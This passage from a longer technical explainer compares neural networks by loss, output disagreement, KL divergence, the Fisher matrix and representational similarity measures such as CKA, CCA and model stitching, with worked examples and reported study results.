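nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and they used 30. The formula works because, in ideal sampling, each quadratic direction raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), while free directions don't raise it. Multiplying the total increase by nβ therefore gives half the number of quadratic directions. They ran four chains of 100 or 200 steps per estimate, which took about 3.5 hours on one H200 processor for the largest model.

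To measure compressibility, they rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, a method called quantization. They then looked for the coarsest grid of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model that needs a finer grid is less compressible. Their theory predicts that the number of bits per weight at this threshold grows in proportion to λ, because a higher λ means a smaller low-loss region, which needs a finer grid.

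Models with higher estimated coefficients did need finer grids. For each model, the relation was nearly linear over a large range of checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect fit), though the fits leave out some of the plotted checkpoints. Other ways of degrading the models gave less consistent results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but the curve for the 6.9-billion-parameter model flattened late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight mostly produced the expected pattern, but adding noise of a fixed size did not. The curves for removing attention heads were too uneven to compare with the coefficient.

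The straight lines are weaker evidence than the R² suggests. For most of the models, the estimated coefficient rises smoothly during training, so anything else that changes steadily during training could produce a similar line. Urdshals and colleagues note that plots against the training step look much the same. The learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, could be one such factor. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that quantization damage in one model stayed fairly constant through 11 trillion tokens of training and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

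The study also can't confirm the size of the coefficients. The estimates are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list them as unrealistic. With such values, their formula would predict less than a millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model. With nβ at 30, even an estimate of 100 means the sampled networks' loss was about 3.3 higher on average, far from the small-ε limit in the definition. The results support using the estimates to compare checkpoints of one model, but not to count its effective parameters.

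### Equal scores, different answers

Both measurements in the Pythia study use only loss. A compressed model whose loss stays within the tolerance could still answer many questions differently from the original model.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. One network gets questions 1 to 90 right and another gets questions 11 to 100 right. Both score 90%, but on 20 of the questions (1 to 10 and 91 to 100) only one of them is right. That is the largest difference possible when each network gets ten questions wrong. There are about 17 trillion sets of ten questions that a network could get wrong, and each gives a score of 90%.

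Real models can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compressed language models could keep nearly the same accuracy while many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips. Singh (2026) collected 1,707 benchmark comparisons of compressed models with their originals in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those 145.

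Singh also compared two methods of compressing the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, to four bits per weight. On 1,000 school-level mathematics problems, averaged over five runs, the two versions scored 74.28% and 73.70%. Only the first version was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the second on 8.54%. The scores therefore differed by 0.58 points, although one version was right and the other wrong on 17.66% of the problems. This was the most extreme of the experiment's eight cases, but in the median case disagreement was still about 13 times the difference in score.

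The same averaging affects the learning coefficient. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) object that, unless the loss is optimal, the region of equal loss around a minimum can contain networks that compute different functions. For example, a linear network might compress each point in the plane to one number and then reconstruct the point from it. If the data are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the network minimizes its error by projecting each point orthogonally onto a line through the origin. Every such line gives an average squared error of ½, but different lines give different outputs. The network has four parameters and two free directions, so λ = 1. One free direction rescales the weights without changing the function, while the other turns the line and changes the outputs. A coefficient computed from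 outputs would count only the first as free and equal 3/2.

### When equal loss forces equal outputs

When the minimum fits the data exactly, however, all networks at that minimum give the same outputs on the data, because squared error is zero only if every output equals the right answer. For the two-parameter network, the zero-loss curve and A's fiber are the same set. Networks that predict probabilities also agree at the minimum if the model can match the true distribution, because the loss is then lowest only where the predicted and true distributions are equal.

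A nearly exact fit also limits how much two networks' outputs can differ. If each network has an average squared error of at most ε, the average squared difference between their outputs is at most 4ε.

Language models are usually not close to an exact fit in this sense. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a positive loss. Qin and colleagues estimated this floor at 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.6, by fitting a formula to their training runs. By the same formula, a model with 600 million parameters would still be about 0.67 above the floor even if it were trained on unlimited fresh text. Two such models could have equal loss while the excess came from different predictions in each.

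An exact fit also determines the outputs only on the fitted data. Suppose network A gets a second hidden unit, which adds b · max(0, x − 1) to its output. The only training input is 1, where this unit adds nothing, so the loss is zero for every b. But changing b changes the output on every input above 1. On input 2, for example, the output is 2 + b.

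## Same outputs

Two networks with equal loss can still give different outputs, and comparing those outputs shows where they differ. Outputs are also all that most users, tests and programs get from a network. If two networks return the same output for every input, no test of their outputs can tell them apart, even if their weights differ.

Comparing outputs doesn't require correct answers, so unlabelled images or text will do. It also works across architectures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), points out that a classifier's outputs have a fixed meaning. The third score, for example, belongs to the same label in both networks, so the outputs don't need to be aligned first. Most measures require only the ability to run the networks. *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks* (2026) describes each model by its predictions on a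 fixed dataset, which allows it to compare kinds of learning algorithm that share no parameter space.

### Counting disagreements

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two networks pick different top labels. It doesn't measure how confident the networks are or whether either is right. The rate can be no higher than the sum of the two networks' error rates and no lower than the difference between them. Klabunde and colleagues describe a normalized version that rescales the rate so that the lower limit becomes 0 and the upper limit becomes 1.

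The correction can matter a lot for accurate networks. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers from different random seeds to sort elliptic curves into two classes. Pairs of networks agreed on an average of 99.2% of the test curves, and Konda concludes that all 50 effectively compute the same function. But each network was right about 99.1% of the time, so two of them could disagree on at most about 1.8% of the curves. They disagreed on 0.8%, which is about 0.45 on the normalized scale. With two classes, networks that are both wrong give the same answer, so these figures imply that two networks shared a little over half of their errors. Independent errors would overlap far less, but the networks are still less alike than they appear from the 99.2% agreement.

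A different correction allows for agreement by chance. Suppose two spam filters each mark a random 5% of messages as spam. They agree on 90.5% of messages, although neither has anything to do with the other. Cohen's kappa compares the disagreement rate D with the agreement pₑ expected from the label frequencies alone:

κ = 1 − D / (1 − pₑ)

Here D is 0.095 and pₑ is 0.905, so κ is 0. But κ does not correct for accuracy. It is about 0.98 for Konda's networks and would still be about 0.96 if their errors were independent.

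Pairwise disagreement rates can also understate how much a group of networks varies. If ten networks each get one question out of 100 wrong, and each misses a different one, any two disagree on 2% of the questions. But at least one network differs from the rest on 10% of the questions. Klabunde and colleagues call this larger share "ambiguity".

### Comparing probabilities

Many networks output probabilities, and a language model that samples its next word uses all of them. The usual way to compare two probability distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

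KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. The result is the average extra loss, in nats, from predicting with q when the answers follow p. It is zero only when p and q are equal. The table compares an anchor network with another network on a yes-or-no question.

| Anchor's probability of yes | Other network's | Same top answer? | Squared difference | KL(anchor‖other) | KL(other‖anchor) |
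|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | no | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes | 0.09 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | yes | 0.0098 | 0.367 | 0.100 |

Which row shows the largest change depends on the measure. The disagreement rate counts only the change from 0.51 to 0.49, which is tiny by every other measure. The squared difference is largest for the change from 0.9 to 0.6. KL(anchor‖other) is largest for the change from 0.9 to 0.999, because the anchor gives "no" a probability of 0.1 and the other network gives it only 0.001.

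KL divergence depends on which network comes first. KL(anchor‖other) is large when the other network assigns almost no probability to an answer that the anchor considers plausible, and infinite when it assigns that answer zero probability. KL(other‖anchor) is large when the roles are reversed. Scherlis and Belrose average KL(anchor‖other) over a dataset of inputs and use the result to define the neighbourhoods whose size they estimate. When neither network is a natural reference, one can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL from each network's output distribution to the average of the two distributions. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

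Two networks with equal outputs have equal loss, but a small KL divergence between their outputs does not guarantee a small difference in loss. If the anchor's probabilities are the true ones, the average KL(anchor‖other) is exactly the other network's excess loss. But suppose the right answer is "yes" half the time and the anchor gives "yes" a probability of 0.999. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99999 has a KL of only 0.0036 nats from the anchor, yet its loss is 2.3 nats higher.

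### Behavioural loss

For networks whose outputs are plain numbers, the natural measure is the average squared difference from the anchor θ*:

L_B(θ) = average over x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Bushnaq and colleagues call this the behavioural loss, which nobody uses for training. They introduced it so they could use the learning coefficient to count the ways of changing a network's parameters without changing its function. The training loss was unsuitable for two reasons.

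The first problem is that different functions can have the same training loss, as the previous section discussed. The second is that the coefficient is only well defined at a minimum, and researchers often want to study networks that have not reached one during training. Networks A, at (w, a) = (1, 1), and C, at (1, 1.1), show both problems when the only input is 1 and the correct output is 1.05. Their losses are equal, and neither is at a minimum, because increasing a slightly would improve A and decreasing it slightly would improve C.

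The behavioural loss around A is (aw − 1)². It is 0 for A and every network with the same output, and 0.01 for C. The loss can't be negative, so the anchor is always a minimum, however badly trained it is. Zero behavioural loss is a stricter condition than equal training loss, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that switching to behavioural loss can't lower the coefficient. In the linear network of the previous section, the coefficient rises from 1 to 3/2.

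Bushnaq and colleagues also want to treat functions that differ only by noise as the same, so they measure the coefficient at a chosen tolerance ε instead of letting ε go to zero. Take one parameter w with behavioural loss 0.01w² + w⁴. When ε is far above 0.0001, the w⁴ term dominates and the coefficient is about ¼, but when ε is far below 0.0001, the 0.01w² term dominates and the coefficient is about ½. They define the effective number of parameters as twice the coefficient, so w counts as about half a parameter at a coarse tolerance and about one at a fine tolerance. They consider the choice of tolerance an open problem, and suggest that variation between training runs with different seeds could set it.

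The behavioural loss also depends on what counts as the output. A classifier first computes raw scores, called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit changes the behavioural loss measured on logits but doesn't change the probabilities. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using KL divergence instead, which compares probability distributions.

### From KL to the Fisher matrix

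For small changes in the parameters, KL has a simple form. Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that the anchor gives to answer y on input x. The average KL between the anchor and a network with parameters θ + δ is

D(δ) = E[ln p_θ(y|x) − ln p_θ+δ(y|x)]

where E averages over the inputs and over answers that follow the anchor's own probabilities. Expanding D in powers of δ takes three steps.

- At δ = 0 the two terms cancel, so D(0) = 0.
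- The gradient at δ = 0 is −E[∇ln p]. Since ∇ln p = ∇p/p, averaging with weights p gives the sum of ∇p over all answers, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so this gradient is zero.
- The matrix of second derivatives at δ = 0 is −E[∇²ln p]. Since ∇²ln p = ∇²p/p − (∇ln p)(∇ln p)ᵀ, and the part with ∇²p/p averages to zero for the same reason, what remains is F = E[(∇ln p)(∇ln p)ᵀ].

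F is the Fisher information matrix, and to second order

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives a similar derivation. For small steps, swapping the two networks changes only higher-order terms, so the direction of KL hardly matters. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) explains that F defines a distance between neighbouring parameter settings, equal to the square root of twice the KL. This distance depends only on the probability distributions, not on how they are parameterized.

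For a single yes-or-no output with logit z, the probability of "yes" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the Fisher matrix for z is the single number p(1 − p). At p = 0.9 that number is 0.09, so a logit step of 0.1 gives a KL divergence between the old and new outputs of about ½ · 0.1² · 0.09 = 0.00045 nats. At p = 0.5 the Fisher number is 0.25 and the same step gives about 0.00125 nats, nearly three times as much. The approximation fails for large steps. Starting from p = 0.9, the formula gives 0.405 nats for a logit step of 3 in either direction, but the true KL divergence is 0.20 nats for the step up and 0.77 for the step down.

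A common shortcut, the "empirical" Fisher matrix, uses the dataset's recorded answers instead of averaging over the network's own probabilities. At p = 0.9, it gives 0.01 if the recorded answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". These average to the true Fisher value of 0.09 only when 90% of the recorded answers are "yes". Because the empirical Fisher depends on the recorded answers, it does not in general measure a change in outputs. Martens (2014) critically examines this substitution in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*.

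### Directions that leave the outputs alone

The formula also applies to networks that output plain numbers, if one treats the output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1. KL is then half the squared difference between the outputs, so the behavioural loss is twice the average KL. For the two-parameter network on input 1, the output is aw and its gradient with respect to (w, a) is (a, w), which gives

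F = [[a², aw], [aw, w²]]

At A, every entry is 1. The estimate is 0.02 nats for the step (0.1, 0.1) and 0 for the step (0.1, −0.1), which has the same length. The second step follows A's fiber, the curve aw = 1, to first order. It changes the output only from 1 to 0.99, and the true value is 0.00005 nats.

This happens with every continuous symmetry. If moving the weights in some direction leaves all outputs unchanged, the derivative of ln p in that direction is zero for every input and answer, so the movement has zero length under F. F is then singular, which means it has no inverse. Changing a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every image also has zero length under F, even though the distance between the old and new weights is not zero. This makes F useful for defining sharpness as well.

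However, a step can change the outputs even when F gives it a value of zero. At w = a = 0, every entry of F is zero, but the step (t, t) with t positive changes the output from 0 to t². Half the squared change in output is ½t⁴, which is fourth order in t and so does not appear in a second-order formula.

Singularity complicates natural gradient descent, a training method that uses F to measure the length of a step. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) derives the method by finding the small step that lowers the loss most for a fixed amount of KL. That step is proportional to −F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss, but a singular F has no inverse. One can instead use the pseudoinverse, which gives the shortest parameter step that has the required effect on the outputs.

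In *Invariance properties of the natural gradient in overparametrised systems*, van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) study how far the method remains independent of the choice of parameters. They prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates can change the direction of the step in parameter space but not the direction in which the outputs move. This is guaranteed only for infinitely small steps. In the earlier training example, A and B, with B at (10, 0.1), both had output 1 and target 2, and a step size of 0.01 took both outputs to about 1.01. With a step size of 1, the pseudoinverse method takes A's output to 2.25 and B's to 2.0001.

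In practice people rarely use the pseudoinverse. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number to the diagonal of F so that an inverse exists (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023, *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*). Damping treats all parameters as having the same scale, which brings back some dependence on the weights. If we add 1 to the diagonal, which is large for this example, a step size of 0.01 takes A to about 1.0067 and B to about 1.0099.

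### Which inputs, and how many

All of these measures depend on the choice of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks can look similar because the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify their differences. The network at the end of the previous section is an extreme case. Its extra hidden unit acts only on inputs above 1, so the network has zero KL from A on any dataset of smaller inputs, however strongly the unit acts on larger ones.

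Even on the right inputs, two networks can have a small average KL and still differ greatly on a few inputs. Scherlis and Belrose used a tolerance of 0.01 nats for a language model with 31 million parameters. An average KL of 0.01 could mean that every input has a KL of 0.01, as when the probability of an answer moves from 0.50 to 0.57. It could also mean that the networks match exactly on 999 inputs out of 1,000 and are 10 nats apart on the other one. If the anchor is certain of its answer on that input, the other network gives the same answer a probability of about 0.00005. With an average of 0.01, at most one input in 100 can have a KL of 1 nat or more.

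A small sample can easily miss rare inputs on which two networks differ. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, found that a few hundred images were enough to estimate the distance between two image classifiers' outputs to within a few percent. This worked because the differences in their experiments were spread over many images. If two networks differ on only one input in 1,000, a random sample of 300 contains no such input 74% of the time, and the estimated distance is then zero.

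### Following the outputs during training

Benjamin and colleagues measured the distance between networks during training as the square root of the average squared difference between their outputs. They trained one convolutional architecture from three random starting points on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks' weights started far apart and moved further apart. Their outputs were nearly the same at the start, changed in almost the same way early in training, and only later diverged.

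In a separate run, they compared how far the weights and the outputs moved. The same movement in weights generally had a larger effect on the outputs early in training than late. For most of the run, the outputs moved less in epochs (passes through the data) when the weights moved further. The outputs also kept changing after the test error levelled off at around epoch 60. So neither the distance between weights nor the error rate would have been a reliable substitute for measuring the outputs.

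They also tested whether limiting changes in the outputs could stop a network from forgetting old tasks. The network learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task in a row, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Penalizing changes in its outputs on 1,024 stored examples preserved performance on the first task better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes in the weights in proportion to the diagonal of F. The output penalty did not outperform synaptic intelligence, which also penalizes changes in the weights.

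In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which varied the architecture, size, optimizer, regularization, data augmentation and random seed. They saved 151,407 models during training. To compare two models, they used the Bhattacharyya distance between their predicted class probabilities p and q, which is −ln Σ√(p(y)q(y)) averaged over inputs. They then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserves the distances between all pairs of models.

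A model's predictions on the 50,000 training images form a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between these points (by a measure called explained stress), and 50 dimensions accounted for 98%. On test images the figures were 63% and 95%. Architecture separated the training paths most, followed by the optimizer and batch size, while the random seed made little difference.

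Some of this is expected, because most networks start near uniform guessing and end near the correct training labels. But networks that started somewhere quite different, because they had first learned random labels, soon joined the same route. Networks that share a route can still differ at the end of training. The median test error was 39.7% for fully connected networks and 9.6% for large residual networks, and two networks with those error rates must disagree on at least 30% of the test images.

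The low dimension may come more from the data than from deep networks. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) show in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that linear models produce the same pattern, and they calculate when it should appear. That depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the inputs' correlation matrix decay, the size of the target outputs relative to the starting weights, and the number of training steps.

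Language models can grow less alike as they improve. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average KL divergence per token between Pythia models trained from five seeds, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, as they began to use context, they diverged sharply, although their loss kept falling. After that the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

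The average again hid a difference between inputs. Trained models with different seeds made similar predictions on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", but on rare tokens their predictions differed more than those of untrained models. The measurements cover only 4,662 tokens of English text, so the exact values are uncertain.

KL per token requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by comparing the probabilities that models assign to 10,000 whole texts. It estimates KL from how much the difference between two models' log-probabilities varies from text to text. The values for fine-tuning, quantization and randomly chosen pairs are medians.

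| Models compared | KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Pythia 410M with different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15–1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pairs across all types | 2.2 |

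On this scale, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits typically changes its outputs more than retraining Pythia 410M from another seed does. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models, but it suggests that a compressed copy can differ from the original more than one might expect. Kishino and colleagues got consistent values from different random samples of the same text collection, but they did not test other kinds of text.

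Kishino and colleagues also compared how much the weights and outputs changed late in Pythia's training, between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while KL grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Ten times as many steps would therefore multiply the squared distance by about 10 and KL by about 1.6. They suggest that many of the weight changes lead to the same or nearly the same function, but they call this explanation preliminary.

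Networks with equal outputs can still respond differently to further training, as A and B did. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Their connections differed, but they had the same input-output function, and even their hidden activity was indistinguishable. Once both began training on a new task, their outputs diverged, and one network's loss stayed on a long plateau that the other's never reached.

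## Same internal representations

Two networks can give the same answers while relying on different features of the input. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on copies with added pixels whose colour indicated the class. The first classifier did about equally well with and without the pixels, but the second did barely better than guessing without them.

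A test on marked photographs alone would have shown two working classifiers. Testing on unmarked photographs would reveal different outputs, but someone would have to suspect the pixels before thinking to leave them out. Comparing the networks' internal computation could help because they already process marked photographs differently, with one relying on the animal and the other on the pixels. A good measure of internal similarity might find that difference before anyone tests the networks on new inputs.

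### Which differences to ignore

To compare representations, researchers run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per hidden unit. For most measures, they first centre each column by subtracting its mean.

Comparing X and Y entry by entry would make little sense because the order of the units is arbitrary and the layers may have different widths. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes the difficulty as choosing which properties are arbitrary, such as the order of the dimensions, and which are fundamental, such as which inputs are nearest neighbours.

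The survey by Klabunde and colleagues sorts measures by the transformations they ignore. A measure can't distinguish two representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores. Some measures ignore only a reordering of the units. Others ignore every rotation and reflection, which includes every reordering. Others ignore every invertible linear map, a still larger set that includes maps that stretch some directions and shrink others.

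### Centered kernel alignment

The best-known measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. In its linear form, with centred columns, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The formula compares two tables of similarities. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ does the same for the other network. If each table is written out as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It runs from 0 to 1.

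Rotating a representation by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves its table unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Multiplying all activations by the same nonzero number scales CKA's numerator and denominator by the same factor. CKA therefore ignores rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. The two-parameter networks A, B and C have proportional hidden values, so every pair has a CKA of 1 on any set of positive inputs that are not all equal, even though C's outputs differ from those of A and B.

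Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same score after any invertible linear map of X or Y. It finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score used here is the average squared correlation across the pairs.

The two measures can disagree in both directions. Suppose the inputs are four pictures: a red circle, a red square, a green circle and a green square. Let "colour" be 1 for red and −1 for green, let "shape" be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and let "match" be colour times shape. Three networks each have two hidden units:

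- X holds colour and shape.
- Y holds colour and 0.1 × shape.
- Z holds colour and 0.1 × match.

| Pair | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.71 | 1 |
| Y and Z | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

For X and Y, the CKA is 16(1 + 0.01) / (4√2 · 4√1.0001), or about 0.71. CCA gives them a perfect score because multiplying Y's second unit by ten, which the next layer could do, recovers X exactly. For Y and Z, CKA is almost perfect because the units that differ have small activations. But if the next layer uses only the sign of the second unit, it gives the same answers for Y and Z on the red pictures and opposite answers on the green ones.

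Kornblith and colleagues give several reasons why a similarity measure shouldn't ignore all linear maps. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any two representations of full rank get the same score, whatever the networks have learned. If the columns are centred, three units are enough for the four pictures. Scale also affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most. Networks trained from different seeds tend to share their largest directions of variation, and a measure that ignores scale can't give those directions extra weight.

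They also proposed testing a measure on two networks with the same architecture but different seeds, where it should rate each layer as most similar to the corresponding layer in the other network. Among ten small convolutional networks, CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time and CCA 10.6%. But on transformers, all the measures they tried did reasonably well, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran the same test on image classifiers and found that CKA was right 96% of the time for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but only 35% for a small vision transformer. The test also assumes that corresponding layers do the same job, which may not be true of two separately trained networks.

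### How much a representation can vary

Braun and colleagues, who showed that the same function allows different representations in linear networks, also tested a nonlinear one. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

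Ordinary training rarely produces elephants, and Braun and colleagues suggest why. Consider the two-parameter network with output aw on input 1, and add independent noise with variance σ² to both weights. The average squared change in output is

(w² + a²)σ² + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.0201 for A, at (1, 1), and 1.0002 for B, at (10, 0.1). Among networks that compute the same function, the balanced one is the least sensitive to weight noise. For two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that all the solutions most robust to weight noise have the same table of dot products between training inputs, so any two of them have a CKA of exactly 1 on the training data. Neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data guarantees this.

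Their experiments with ReLU networks support the same conclusion. Rescaling units or adding useless ones left the function unchanged but made accuracy fall faster when noise was added to the weights. A high CKA between two trained networks may therefore partly reflect a shared tendency toward small, balanced weights. This similarity is real, but comparing outputs can't detect it, and it doesn't show that the networks compute the same function.

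### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can make use of another's representation. One takes the first layers of one network, the sender, and the last layers of another, the receiver, and puts a small map T between them:

stitched(x) = receiver's last layers (T (sender's first layers (x)))

T is usually affine: it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. Training adjusts only T, normally to get the right answers on the task. If the stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver alone, researchers count the two representations as similar. Stitching has an advantage over CKA because differences that don't affect the answers don't lower the score. It would treat X and Y above as equivalent, since T can multiply shape by ten.

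Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether a high score means that two networks use the same information. They trained a sender to classify images by background colour and a receiver to classify them by the digit's shape. They then trained the stitching layer T on images in which each digit always had its own colour. At all five depths they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

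The sender might still have passed on information about shape, so they replaced it with a network trained on plain coloured patches and used a receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested T on the patches, which contain no digits. The stitched network reached 100% at every depth, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own task.

Another experiment replaced the sender's activations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. These also stitched successfully into a digit classifier. The table shows the percentage of inputs classified correctly in experiments with larger networks (ResNet-50). The "Stylized" networks were trained on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with textures altered so that they no longer indicate the class.

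| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for ImageNet into Stylized, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. It is unsurprising that noise beats this baseline, since well-separated clusters are much easier to classify than photographs. But by the usual interpretation of stitching, the noise and the ImageNet network's later representations would still count as similar. The birdsong result is weaker because the photographs beat the baseline only at the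 final layer.

Noise can pass the test at a late layer. Before ResNet-18's final layer, each input is a vector of 512 numbers, and an affine map can send ten random centres in that space to any ten points, including points that the receiver labels 0 to 9. When Smith and colleagues added more noise around the centres, the clusters became harder to separate and accuracy fell. High stitching accuracy therefore shows that the sender separates the classes well enough for T to move each one to where the receiver gives the required label, but not that sender and receiver separate them using the same evidence. Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because training may have failed to find a good T.

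Balogh and Jelasity found a more basic failure when they stitched layers within a single network. A layer should be most similar to itself, but stitching trained on the task gave that result only 64% of the time for ResNet-18 and 24% for the vision transformer. They argue that T can raise accuracy by producing activations unlike any that the receiver normally has. When they instead fitted T to reproduce the receiver's own activations, which they call direct matching, the layer was most similar to itself every time.

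Direct matching does not solve the problem of the marked photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched the network that relied on the pixels into the ordinary classifier, and even direct matching gave high similarity in the deep layers. Testing on the marked data cannot reveal what the sender ignores. Similarly, if every circle in a dataset is red and every square is green, T can translate colour into shape without error.

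To fix this, they start from random noise and generate an artificial input x′ for each training image x, which the sender represents almost identically to x. They then train T to reproduce the receiver's response to x′, and test the stitched network on ordinary test images. If the receiver treats x and x′ very differently, T learns the wrong translation and agreement falls. With this change, similarity between the pixel network and the ordinary classifier quickly dropped to chance, while two ordinary classifiers with different seeds remained more alike. The experiments covered only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of true similarity to check the scores against. The method also relies on generated inputs, so it only partly fulfils the hope of finding the difference in the marked photographs alone.

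### Similar representations, different predictions

In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues chose a task simple enough that they could largely work out how the networks solve it. The inputs were strings of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. A two-layer transformer can calculate the nesting depth in its first layer and use it in the second to look up the matching bracket. The second layer's keys and queries carry the depth, so one would expect networks with similar keys and queries to make similar predictions.

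They trained networks of widths from 16 to 256, with three seeds per width, and compared networks of the same width. Wider networks had more similar keys and queries, as measured by CKA, but their predictions agreed less often on strings nested ten to twenty deep. The similarity of the outputs of the second layer's feedforward part, which comes after attention, tracked this agreement more closely. With only three seeds per width, the trend could be partly chance, but it shows how much measured similarity can depend on which part of a network one compares.

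A representation can also contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* reports experiments that removed parts of networks and recorded how the representations and the networks' performance changed. Every similarity measure tested was more sensitive to what a linear classifier could read from the representation than to the network's own performance.

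### Choosing a measure

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of its tests ask whether networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or outputs. The other four check the measures against known differences, such as whether the networks were trained on random labels or how far apart two layers are. No measure did well throughout. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for vision was the rarely used Jaccard similarity, which measures how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between the two representations.

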